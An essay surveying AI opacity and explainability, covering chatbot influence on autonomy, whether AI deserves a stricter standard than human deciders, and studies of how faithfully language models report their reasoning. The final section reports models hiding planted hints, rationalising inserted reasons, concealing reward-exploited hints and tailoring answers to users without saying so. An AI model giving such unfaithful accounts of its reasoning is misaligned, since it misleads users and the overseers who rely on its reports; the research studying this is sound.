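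Neil Levy, commenting on Doris, gives a more useful way to tell these cases apart. Ballot order mainly affects voters who know little about the candidates or are nearly indifferent between them. If a well-informed voter is indifferent, either vote expresses her values equally well. Similarly, if Marta thought the jobs were about equally good, her liking for the recruiter did her little harm. If she cared most about responsibility and the large firm offered more of it, her liking for the recruiter led her away from what she valued. The chatbot's slant would likewise matter little if Owen thought his options were about equally good, and a lot if it led him away from what he valued.

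Levy adds that a hidden process can help people respond to good reasons even if they would reject the process once they learned about it. For example, people tend to accept default settings, which is often sensible because a default that suits hardly anyone is unlikely to last. The chatbot's slant might similarly help Owen if it reflected how people with his priorities had fared in small firms, but if the small firm had paid for the slant, it would help him only by luck.

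### Whose hidden processes they are

Many people will still feel that Marta's liking is her own in a way that the chatbot's slant is not Owen's. The simplest defence of this feeling is that the liking is a state of her mind, but that does not show that she chose more autonomously. An implicit bias is also a state of mind, and a committee member who sincerely rejects racial prejudice does not govern himself any better because the prejudice is in his own head. Outside influences can also create states of mind. If an advertiser gets people to associate a car with freedom, the association is then in their minds, and Owen's belief that the small firm is better is likewise his own as soon as he holds it. Having the process inside oneself may matter for responsibility, since we expect the committee member to work on his bias and do not expect Owen to repair the chatbot.

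A stronger defence is that a person's history and values have shaped the mental processes she cannot observe. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse without being able to say how she knows. She learned deliberately what to look for, and years of practice have made the skill automatic, so she has good reason to treat the hunch as her own judgement. A chatbot's parameters, by contrast, come from other people's writing and a company's decisions about training.

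This works for trained skills but not for implicit biases, which people absorb from their surroundings and which may conflict with their values, or for the effects of advertising, which are part of almost everyone's history. It doesn't help much in Marta's case either. If she liked the recruiter because he resembled a favourite uncle, her liking came from her history rather than her values. A chatbot that had learned from years of Owen's own considered decisions might reflect his values better than Marta's liking for the recruiter reflects hers.

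The best defence is that a company controls the chatbot. The company trained it, can change it, and may profit from what it recommends, whereas nobody arranged for Marta to like the recruiter. This defence should object only to someone steering a person, without her knowledge, towards ends she does not share. It should not demand that autonomous people be free of influence. In *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, Cavalli argues that autonomy is a process that a person's surroundings can strengthen or weaken, and quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who dismissed freedom from influence as a fantasy.

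Usually nobody else controls a person's implicit bias, so the defence counts it as the person's own. But the committee member acts against his values, so freedom from others' control is not enough for autonomy. Advertising is a bigger problem for the contrast with machines, because advertisers can exploit processes that people do not notice in themselves. Lambert and Dennett raise a similar difficulty for Doris. His account relies on people influencing each other in conversation, but people have long exploited others' habits of returning favours and deferring to authority. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, volunteers followed instructions to give what they believed were painful electric shocks. Lambert and Dennett point out that this was also a kind of collaboration, supposedly for the sake of science.

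Control therefore matters, but it does not neatly separate people from machines. Suppose the small firm had picked its recruiter because applicants found him hard to refuse. Marta would then be in much the same position as Owen would be if the firm had paid for the chatbot's slant. If the slant was an accident of training, his position would be closer to hers in the original case. Some difference would remain, because the company could use the slant to its own advantage without his noticing. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, hold that being subject to someone's unchecked power makes a person less free even if that power is never used. This worry is slight for Owen, who consulted the chatbot once and can go elsewhere. It is more serious for someone who asks a chatbot about every important decision.

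### Tools that become part of the mind

An advocate of AI could answer that such a heavily used system is no longer separate from its user. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can include things outside the body. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. To visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while a woman named Inga recalls it. We would say that Inga believed the museum was at that address even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers concluded that we should say the same of Otto before he looks it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. If a chatbot could become part of its user's mind in this way, its hidden workings would be no more foreign to the user than those of the user's own brain.

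Otto always has the notebook with him, finds things in it easily and trusts it automatically. He also wrote the entries himself after accepting them as true, although Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this was essential. Owen's single conversation falls far short of these conditions. Someone who consults an AI assistant all day may always have it available and trust it automatically, but she has not written or approved what it will tell her tomorrow.

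Even if the assistant counted as part of her mind, a slant in it would still be harmful. Suppose a restaurant pays Otto's carer to write in his notebook that the restaurant is his favourite. If the notebook is only a tool, she has given him false information, but if it is part of his mind, she has tampered with his memory, which seems worse. So if the extended mind reply is right, outside control is more troubling, and the user has a stronger claim to decide who may alter the system.

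A tool can also feel like part of a person without being any easier to understand. In *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, Wheeler distinguishes two senses in which technology can be called transparent. In the first, the opposite of opacity, someone can understand its inner workings. In the second, a skilled user stops noticing it. A carpenter hammering smoothly attends to the work and not to the hammer, and a blind person experiences the world through her cane. The brain is usually transparent only in the second sense, and a neural network could be too.

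That combination worries Wheeler because neural networks sometimes classify things differently from people. In one experiment, a network that had learned to recognise cars failed to recognise them after researchers altered the pictures too slightly for a person to see. He imagines a supermarket trolley that uses such a network to judge how healthy each product is and shows the result as a colour. A practised shopper would respond to the colours without thinking about them. If the network classified a product differently from how she would, she would follow it without noticing.

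Some philosophers have held that a tool must go unnoticed in use to count as part of the mind. Smart, Andrada and Clowes reject this requirement in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, and also deny that facts about experience can determine what belongs to a mind. If they are right, a chatbot would not become part of Owen's mind merely because he had stopped noticing it, and a design that made him notice it again would not by itself prevent it from being part of his mind.

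Wheeler wants designers to seek a middle course between tools that go unnoticed and tools that keep interrupting. His model is the road sign, which a driver notices and can disagree with while driving. He also discusses a device that researchers tested on real supermarket trolleys. Lights showed how far a product had travelled, and a simple face showed how the shopper's choices compared with a social norm. Shoppers said it did not disturb them, though it slowed them down, and they checked more alternatives when the face was neutral or unhappy. Wheeler takes the slower pace as evidence that they could assess the device critically, but they may just have wanted a happier face.

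A chatbot built on this model might have listed Owen's priorities, shown which firm did better on each, and marked where it lacked information. He could then have disagreed with it without knowing anything about neural networks, but only on points where he had an opinion of his own or some way to check.

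## Whether AI should be held to a higher standard than human deciders

A job applicant cannot see how an employer's scoring program works, but she could not have seen how the members of a hiring committee reasoned either. According to the equal opacity argument, she therefore has no special complaint against the program.

### The case against a double standard

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan made this case in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They were answering demands such as one from a committee of the British House of Lords. In 2018 it said that nobody should use an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues replied that human deciders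 could not meet such a demand. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human deciders often do not know what produced their decisions, and they rationalise afterwards without noticing.
2. People nevertheless accept explanations from them that mention only beliefs and aims.
3. AI systems can supply explanations of much the same kind.
4. The standard of explanation should depend on how much is at stake, not on who or what decides.
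5. So AI systems need not meet a higher standard than human deciders.

The idea of explaining by beliefs and aims comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished it from explaining something by its physics or by its design, meaning how its parts work together. If Mary stays in on Saturday night, her friends want to hear that she overspent last week and is saving for a home, not how her nerve cells behaved. Zerilli and colleagues think people want the same kind of explanation for official decisions. The person affected mainly wants to know how much each factor counted, and a program can often provide that without anyone examining its inner workings. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than a tenth of her driving at night.

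They support a right to explanation and disagree only about its form. They worry that stricter demands on AI would keep accurate systems out of the fields that need them most. They accept that regulators could be stricter with AI if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

The claim that human deciders are opaque has considerable support. Trial judges decide whether to believe a witness partly from the witness's manner, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn those decisions. But Morris and colleagues found that people choosing between homes could report quite accurately how much each feature had influenced their choice. The philosopher Uwe Peters objects that Zerilli and colleagues move from the claim that people are frequently mistaken about their motives to the conclusion that human decisions are no more transparent than those of algorithms. People could frequently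 be mistaken and still give many accurate explanations.

Zerilli and colleagues also consider whether algorithms need a stricter standard because one program can decide about millions of people. They answer that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, and that a wider impact means higher stakes whether a person or a program decides. But the comparison also gives their critics some support, because supreme courts usually publish long reasons that lawyers can scrutinize, while the owner of a hiring program can affect as many people without publishing anything. By the authors' own principle, an employer using such a program should explain much more than a small firm's hiring committee does.

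Another objection is that nobody can punish a program for deciding badly. One reply is that threats of dismissal or disgrace exist to counter bad human motives, which programs don't have. That is true, but the companies that build and buy programs have motives of their own, such as saving money on checking them.

### Why people feel they understand a judge

In three experiments that Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner mention in *The Human Black-Box* (2022), participants demanded less transparency from human deciders than from algorithms. The researchers suspected this was partly because people wrongly believe they understand how others decide. Earlier work had shown that people overestimate how well they understand mechanical devices and public policies until they have to explain them.

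Bonezzi and colleagues recruited about 400 people online for each of three further experiments. Some participants read about a judge estimating whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter assessing video interviews, or a radiologist looking for osteoarthritis in scans. Others read about an algorithm doing the same job. Half the participants immediately rated how well they understood the process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The other half first had to explain it in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they did not know something.

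| Decision | Human, rated at once | Algorithm, rated at once | Human, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Video interview | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Participants who gave a rating immediately felt they understood the human decider much better than the algorithm. Having to explain the process lowered ratings for both, but by about twice as much or more for the human, so most of the difference disappeared.

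The researchers think people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another person would make it the same way. To test this, they told some of 400 new participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend, and told the rest that it is very difficult. Those told it was easy felt they understood a judge better (4.64 against 3.76), but the two groups' ratings for an algorithm hardly differed (3.96 against 3.99). In another experiment, writing about how they differed from a radiologist reduced people's sense of understanding one from 4.17 to 3.25, but writing about how they differed from an algorithm caused no such drop.

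These results weaken Rubel and colleagues' suggestion that people are well adapted to understanding each other, because some of that understanding may be only a feeling. However, the ratings measured confidence, not accuracy. Someone who struggles to describe how a judge assesses risk might still predict the judge's decisions better than an algorithm's. Bonezzi and colleagues also note that their participants knew nothing about how the particular decider worked, unlike a defendant who has read a judge's reasons.

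People may have better grounds for trusting experts than algorithms. In *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, Young (2022) points out that becoming a judge takes years of competition, so a judge's career is some evidence of sound judgement. An algorithm could earn trust in a similar way, through a record of good decisions.

If people accept thin explanations from committees partly because of an illusion, their acceptance is a poor reason to settle for equally thin explanations from programs. The applicant could just as well conclude that she should have been asking committees for fuller explanations.

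### Faulty designs and features without names

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh describe two kinds of situation in which an algorithm should be more transparent than a person. One is when a fault can be understood only by someone who knows the system's design. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, crashed and killed 189 people after its automatic stability system pushed the nose down. The system relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed and was giving the wrong angle. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that one broken sensor could mislead the whole system. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it is accurate as far as it goes, but it would not give them that information.

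Design can also help explain human behaviour. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, his doctor attributes the shouting to the disorder, not to a wish to insult people. But doctors can seldom trace a decision to the brain's wiring, whereas engineers can often examine and change an algorithm's design. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes people more responsible for what algorithms do, and so gives them a reason to demand more transparency. They also mention, without developing the point, that people have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive inspection. Programs have no such right, although their owners may claim trade secrets.

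The crash shows that investigators and engineers need explanations of a system's design, but not that passengers or the rejected applicant do. Zerilli and colleagues could therefore accept the example and still say that the applicant should get the kind of explanation a committee would give, though that kind wouldn't be enough for everyone. If a fault made the scoring program treat every foreign diploma as missing, someone would have to examine its design before the applicant could get a correct explanation.

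The other situation arises when nothing has gone wrong but no belief or aim describes what the system is doing. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a neural network that recognises dogs from 1,200 numbers, each giving the colour of one pixel. The network combines the pixels into further features, and its answer might depend heavily on one like this:

x₁⁷ × (1 / x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

The network's formula is exact, but it does not match any belief a person could recognise, such as the belief that dogs have four legs. Turning the second pixel blue might have made the network classify one picture as a dog, but the same change may make no difference in the next picture. Dennett holds that it makes sense to credit something with a belief only if doing so helps to predict its behaviour, and crediting the network with a belief about the second pixel would not help to predict how it classifies other pictures.

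How much this affects the applicant depends on the program's inputs. If it scores years of experience and exam grades, the employer can tell her that two more years of experience would have got her an interview, and nobody has to decide whether the program has beliefs. If it scores a video of her, the inputs are pixels, and the employer may have nothing comparable to tell her. A separate program could produce an approximate explanation, perhaps that she seemed unenthusiastic. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has pointed out that such an explanation cannot match the original model completely, because if it did, it would be equal to the model and nobody would need the original.

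### Familiar and unfamiliar processes

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* (2024), Hill argues that even if Zerilli and colleagues are right that people and AI systems are equally transparent, it might not follow that they deserve equal trust. According to him, trust also depends on what the hidden processes are like. Human ones evolved slowly, in similar environments, and are much the same in everyone, while AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different purposes. Hill concludes that human hidden processes are more stable, more uniform and safer than those of AI systems.

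Hill's most dramatic example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worries that an AI system might carry out its instructions in a way that destroys humanity, such as by turning the universe into paper clips. No human official would choose to do that, however poorly she understood her own motives. The plausible reasons an AI system gave for its choices might even hide the danger. Hill's more ordinary worry is about discrimination. People are prejudiced in predictable ways, but an AI system could disadvantage a group in new ways that are harder to detect.

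Hill imagines the situation reversed to show that he is not simply biased against machines. If there were new kinds of human who changed as fast as AI systems do, grew up in wildly different environments and might be indifferent to other people's welfare, Hill thinks we should not let them make important decisions about us either. And if there were only one kind of AI, which people had observed for a long time and found as predictable as themselves, the relevant difference between humans and AI might disappear.

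Familiarity does help people plan. The student hoping for a government job has spent her life among people, so she has some idea of what impresses an interviewer, even if she overestimates how much she knows. She has no comparable experience of GOV-1. But uniformity among human deciders is not always good for applicants. If nearly all committees share a bias against foreign-sounding names, an applicant with such a name has few other places to apply, and the bias is no less harmful because it is familiar. Hill also doesn't measure how uniform human deciders are. Two judges may treat the same defendant differently, while a program with fixed settings can give the same file the same score every time.

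His objection is therefore strongest against new or frequently changing systems. An employer that has used the same simple program and studied its decisions for ten years may be better able to predict how the program will treat the next applicant than how a new manager will.

### Giving a reason as making a commitment

Peters finds a different contrast, in what happens after someone gives a reason. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected a candidate because he lacked experience. She is describing her decision, but on a view philosophers call mindshaping, she is also committing herself. Other people now expect her to treat a lack of experience as a reason next time. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the following week, they will accuse her of inconsistency. People learn as they grow up to make their words and actions agree, because others find it hard to cooperate with them otherwise.

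As a result, an explanation that is false when given can become more accurate later. Suppose the recruiter rejected the candidate because he reminded her of a former colleague, but cited experience instead. Her explanation of that decision remains false, but she now has a motive to give experience weight in later decisions. If she does, her explanation will describe fairly well how she now decides. Peters's evidence includes the choice blindness experiments in which people later kept to choices they had been tricked into defending.

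He compares her with LIME, a program that explains the decisions of complex models. LIME makes small changes to the information about a case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. For instance, it might explain a flu diagnosis by the patient's sneezing, headache and lack of fatigue. The diagnostic model never receives this explanation and keeps working as before.

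Peters imagines a model that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend by relying on ethnicity, which is correlated with age and criminal history in the records. An explanation program might wrongly identify age as the basis for the predictions. Because of the correlation, people could still use this explanation to predict many of the model's outputs, but it would remain false until a programmer noticed and corrected the error, whereas a human decider who had cited age would tend to start taking age into account. Developers could force the model to follow its explanation too, but then the explanation's simple formula would determine the decisions, and they would lose the accuracy for which they chose a complex model.

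The same example shows a limit of commitment. Peters says only that the stated reason becomes one of the causes of later decisions, so an official who starts considering age may still consider ethnicity. Any remaining prejudice will be harder to detect because the official's explanation is now partly true.

Because others rarely accuse people of inconsistency, Peters infers that people usually keep to their stated reasons. But such accusations could be rare because others seldom see enough decisions to compare. A rejected applicant sees only her own letter, and since no two candidates are alike, a committee can hold inexperience against one and overlook it in another without anybody noticing. Peters expects people to keep to their stated reasons most where they check each other's reasoning, as in medicine and the courts, and he claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent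 than those of AI systems. He also does not oppose opaque AI in general. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) stresses how similar human and AI opacity are and denies that scientists need full transparency before they can trust research that uses AI.

Where commitment works, it helps people subject to a decision plan. If the applicant reapplies to the same committee with better references, its members have some reason to count them in her favour, even if her references had nothing to do with the first refusal. But a different employer has made no such commitment to her.

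An employer that uses a program can make a similar commitment on the program's behalf. If the employer announces that the program requires two years' experience and then finds that it doesn't, the employer can change the program. A simple checklist will follow its published criteria more consistently than a committee will. Peters's contrast therefore applies mainly to organisations that attach an explanation program to a complex model and take no responsibility for making the explanations true. He warns that people may trust such explanations too much, because they are used to hearing reasons from people who can be expected to stand by them.

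### Chatbots and their earlier answers

The contrast with LIME does not carry over directly to chatbots. A language model writes its answer a piece at a time, calculating each piece from all the text so far, including what it has already written. If it writes out a chain of thought first, that reasoning can influence the answer. If it tells the nurse to retrain because of the regular hours, those words are part of its input when he asks his next question. Because the same system gives both the advice and the reasons, its explanations can affect what it does next, whether or not they accurately describe what produced the advice.

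*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) measured this kind of influence in 22 language models with public parameters. For example, a model might first answer whether chess is a sport, and then whether it is mainly a hobby. The researchers changed a single piece of text in the earlier answer to test how much that answer affected the later one. They call the effect self-commitment. Within each model, it depended on a single pattern of internal activity that was the same across topics.

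That is more than LIME can do, but much less than the commitment Peters describes. A recruiter remembers the reason she gave the last candidate and can apply it to the next. A chatbot that assesses each application in a new conversation carries nothing over unless someone has stored it, because writing a reason does not change the model's parameters. If the nurse and a colleague ask a chatbot for career advice on the same evening, its answer to one does not constrain its answer to the other.

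Outsiders can also alter or remove the effect. In one of the models, a change to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) reversed how it used its earlier answer. The researchers could remove self-commitment by suppressing the pattern behind it, usually with little loss of general ability. Employers can put pressure on their recruiters, but they can't directly turn off the effect in them.

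Being influenced by an earlier statement is also different from being answerable for it. A person who breaks her word may lose her colleagues' trust, and she knows it. *On General Language Understanding* (2023) argues that in real use people treat understanding as a social commitment, which includes giving justifications when challenged, and expresses doubt that such commitment can exist without human involvement. A company could make itself answerable by promising to correct a chatbot whose advice contradicts its stated reasons, but the nurse would need some way to find out whether the company had kept its promise.

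Consistency might not help him anyway. If the chatbot's first answer was a hasty yes, that answer could make its later replies more favourable to accountancy. Similarly, if the colleague he might have asked told him to go for it, she might then look for reasons why she was right. With the chatbot, he can get around this by starting a new conversation and asking about the drawbacks.

### Explanations from whoever decides

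Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen argue that it makes no difference in principle whether a person or a machine made a decision. Under this symmetry thesis, whether an unexplained decision is objectionable depends on what was decided and whether the decider can justify it. They reject what they call the asymmetry thesis, the view that people have a special right to an explanation because a machine made the decision.

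People let programs choose their songs and their route home without asking why. But if an overworked doctor phones a patient to say that he has heart trouble and needs surgery, and explains nothing, the patient has as much reason to complain as if a computer had sent the message. Jongepier and Keymolen add that no decision is purely automated, because people chose the training data, set the thresholds and bought the system for the hospital. They therefore call decisions dominantly automated or dominantly human, and want a right to explanation to make the people behind a system come forward.

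They derive the right to an explanation from what they call deliberative agency, a person's ability to form judgements and plans and act on them for reasons of her own. Since nobody can deliberate without relevant knowledge, withholding it can damage this ability. They propose two conditions for the right. First, the missing knowledge must matter to beliefs or goals that are important to the person's identity or way of life. Missing a meeting because you didn't know a roundabout was closed is too trivial to count. Second, some person or institution must have the knowledge or be responsible for providing it, so nobody wrongs us by failing to explain what physicists have yet to discover.

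The applicant probably meets both conditions, whether a program or a committee rejected her. The symmetry thesis is based on much the same view of human opacity as Zerilli and colleagues', but its conclusion is more demanding. If committees and programs are equally obscure about important decisions, she is owed a better explanation in either case. Jongepier and Keymolen still expect people to need explanations from automated systems more often, because we usually understand them less well than we understand our friends and partners. Bonezzi's experiments are a reason to be careful with that expectation when the human decider is a stranger.

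Vaassen's argument about planning doesn't depend on a double standard either, since it applies to human deciders too. If GOV-1 were a secretive panel of officials, the student would be just as unable to prepare.

The two accounts differ on what a good explanation contains. Jongepier and Keymolen think it should give reasons, because people affected by decisions mainly want reasons rather than causes, so that they can evaluate the decision and perhaps contest it. If someone asks Frederik why he ordered a vegetarian dish, he might give a cause, that his parents were vegetarians, or a reason, that eating less meat reduces emissions. *Justifiability and AI* notes the criticism that explanation programs merely rationalise an algorithm's decisions, and likewise argues for asking whether the algorithm is justifiable.

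A justification may be what someone needs most if she wants to appeal a decision, but if she wants to plan, one that had no effect on the result can leave her worse off than no explanation. For example, if a committee rejects an applicant because of implicit bias but cites her references, improving them will not help her next time. Vaassen uses implicit bias to argue that even when all the deciders are human, the right explanation is not always about their beliefs and aims. This is a more direct objection to Zerilli and colleagues than any difference between brains and computers, because it means the kind of explanation they would accept from AI is sometimes inadequate from people.

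A single standard can still require more work from an employer that uses a program. Zerilli and colleagues agree with Günther and Kasirzadeh that deciders should be as transparent as they reasonably can be, and it is sometimes much easier to find out what made a difference with software. An employer can run the same application through a program a thousand times, changing the name, the references or the years of experience, and see what happens to the score. A committee asked to consider the same applicant twice would remember her. Vaassen admits that such tests can mislead, but adds that any explanation leaves things out, and that rejecting the tests only for this omission would hold AI to a higher standard. An employer that could run the tests and chooses not to has less excuse for an unhelpful rejection letter than a committee whose members don't know what swayed them.

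## How accurately AI systems report their own reasoning

The program that turned the applicant down produces only a score, so someone has to test it from outside or attach a separate explanation program to find out why. The nurse can ask the language model for its reasons. Language models will give reasons for almost any answer they have produced, and those reasons usually sound sensible. The reasons people give for choices they never made usually sound sensible too, so AI researchers have begun to test models' reasons much as psychologists test people's.

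### Reasons before and after the answer

Many current models write out a chain of thought before answering, and that reasoning can help cause the answer. An explanation that the user asks for afterwards cannot have caused the answer, so it will be faithful only if the model correctly infers what did, or if the same causes also shape the explanation.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that a chain of thought can change an answer without the model's later explanation mentioning it. The researchers asked three models for 50 different lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Without any intervention, the models included the expected name, such as Einstein for that list, more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the chain of thought as if the model had written it.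 A mild version gave a passable reason for leaving Einstein out, that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. In an extreme version, the reason was that he was human and the model hated humans. After the extreme version, between 8 and 26 per cent of lists still included the expected name, depending on the model.

When the researchers asked why the name was missing, the models gave the extreme inserted reason 1, 5 and 18 per cent of the time, and the mild one 14, 35 and 71 per cent. Otherwise they usually gave a more respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a variety of fields. This resembles the card trick in which people defended a photograph they had not chosen, except that here the real reason was written in the model's own chain of thought. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because a model would hardly ever write the extreme reason unprompted.

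Users of the leading commercial models can rarely make this comparison themselves because the developers do not publish the full chain of thought. Hao and colleagues had to leave these models out for the same reason.

### Planting a hint

Nobody can look up the true cause of a model's answer, so researchers usually test faithfulness by introducing a likely cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check the chain of thought for a mention of the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought includes one.

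Miles Turpin and others introduced this kind of test in 2023. They arranged worked examples so that their answers followed a pattern, or attributed one answer to an authority. These cues changed the models' answers, but the models' chains of thought did not mention them. In 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Yanda Chen and others, tested two models that, unlike the earlier ones, had been specially trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hints were longer than those that mentioned them, so the detail in an account did not show that it was complete. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints did so more often but mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

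Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with public parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Another AI model judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not reliably more faithful. The rate also varied greatly with the kind of hint, as the figures for the five hints that consisted of added text show.

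| What the hint told the model | Changed answers whose chain of thought acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

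The models most often left out the influences that are most common in ordinary conversation: their own supposed earlier statements and other people's opinions. The nurse's chatbot is much more likely to receive an opinion than a stolen answer key.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study, compared with 39 per cent a year earlier. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may also have changed. Judging the same answers by a second method raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. The results therefore don't show that models became twice as honest in a year, and no single rate should be quoted as the faithfulness of AI.

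For most users, the final answer matters more than the chain of thought. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought showed signs of the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young sees this as systematic suppression, but a more innocent explanation is that the models were asked to pick an answer, not to list everything that affected it, and a short answer leaves most things out. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

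### Tailoring an answer to the user

A newer experiment comes closer to the nurse's situation. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models with public parameters, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. They asked the models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied information about the user's outlook. This information came either in the user's message or through a tool, as it would if a chatbot searched the user's email. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as the emails themselves, from which the model had to work out what the user thought.

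The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought behind answers that matched the user's outlook recorded a decision to tailor the answer. In all 15 models, it recorded one less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in a message, and less often when the model had to infer the outlook from raw material. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

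However, an answer can match someone's outlook by coincidence. If information from a tool has less influence on the model, a larger share of the matches will be coincidences, with no influence to acknowledge. This could explain part of the difference. Consistent with this, matching answers were rarest when the model had to infer the outlook from material it got through a tool.

Instructions did not reliably help. The researchers told the models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and state how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap in unacknowledged tailoring between information in the user's message and information from a tool in seven models, and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unacknowledged tailoring became more common when the information was in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their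 reasoning made little difference.

If a nurse tells a chatbot that he hates night shifts, its chain of thought may well mention that it is taking this into account. The chain of thought is less likely to mention this if the chatbot finds the same complaint in his email, and he may not remember that the complaint is there.

A chain of thought can also contain steps that do not affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares a model's responses to 100 questions with and without a planted hint. At least one step affected the answer in 58 per cent of the responses without a hint, but in only 15 per cent of those with a hint. The hint had apparently settled many answers before the reasoning began. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), small models trained on school mathematics sometimes reached the right answer after invalid working, which happened in 31.6 per cent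 of correct answers to the hardest problems. A correct answer therefore does not guarantee that the steps before it are sound, though this finding does not establish that the working misdescribed the computation.

### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

Hint tests are designed to catch failures, but a reader may still learn a good deal about how a model decides from an incomplete explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much a model's explanation helps an observer predict its other answers.

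In one task, a model read a short description of a patient, judged whether he had heart disease and explained its judgement. Other AI models then predicted its judgement of a similar patient who differed in one or two respects, such as age. They made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

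gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the predictors were right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 85 per cent with it, the gain would be 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25, meaning they made a quarter fewer errors with the explanation.

The gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

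Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor who read them got the next answer wrong. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The principle sounds like a firm commitment, so a reader who relied on it would have wrongly predicted that the model would stay on course again.

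The patients in these tasks came from tidy tables of medical data, whereas *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviour in real conversations. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for the numbers a piece of code could return in 26 of 30 attempts. The code labelled two quantities "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. Few people would have guessed that the misleading labels had caused the error.

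Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such cases and trained two models to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved, even on planted hints, which were not in their training. They became roughly as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had only read the same conversations. In a separate comparison of two small models, each learned to predict the other as well as it predicted itself. The researchers therefore found no evidence that a model has inside information about its own behaviour.

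Mayne and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, but they tested many larger models, and size may matter. Users can benefit somewhat from explanations even if the dispute isn't settled. But a model may explain itself only by inferring what would plausibly have caused its answer, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. If so, its explanations will fail when its behaviour is strangest, as with the misleading labels, which is when users most need them.

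Models trained to give full explanations, not just yes-or-no answers, helped weaker AI predictors but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Preferences that nobody could guess

Researchers can test whether a model can report something that common sense would not supply by giving it random preferences. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They trained both to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between -100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training examples contained 50 of each character's choices but never the weights.

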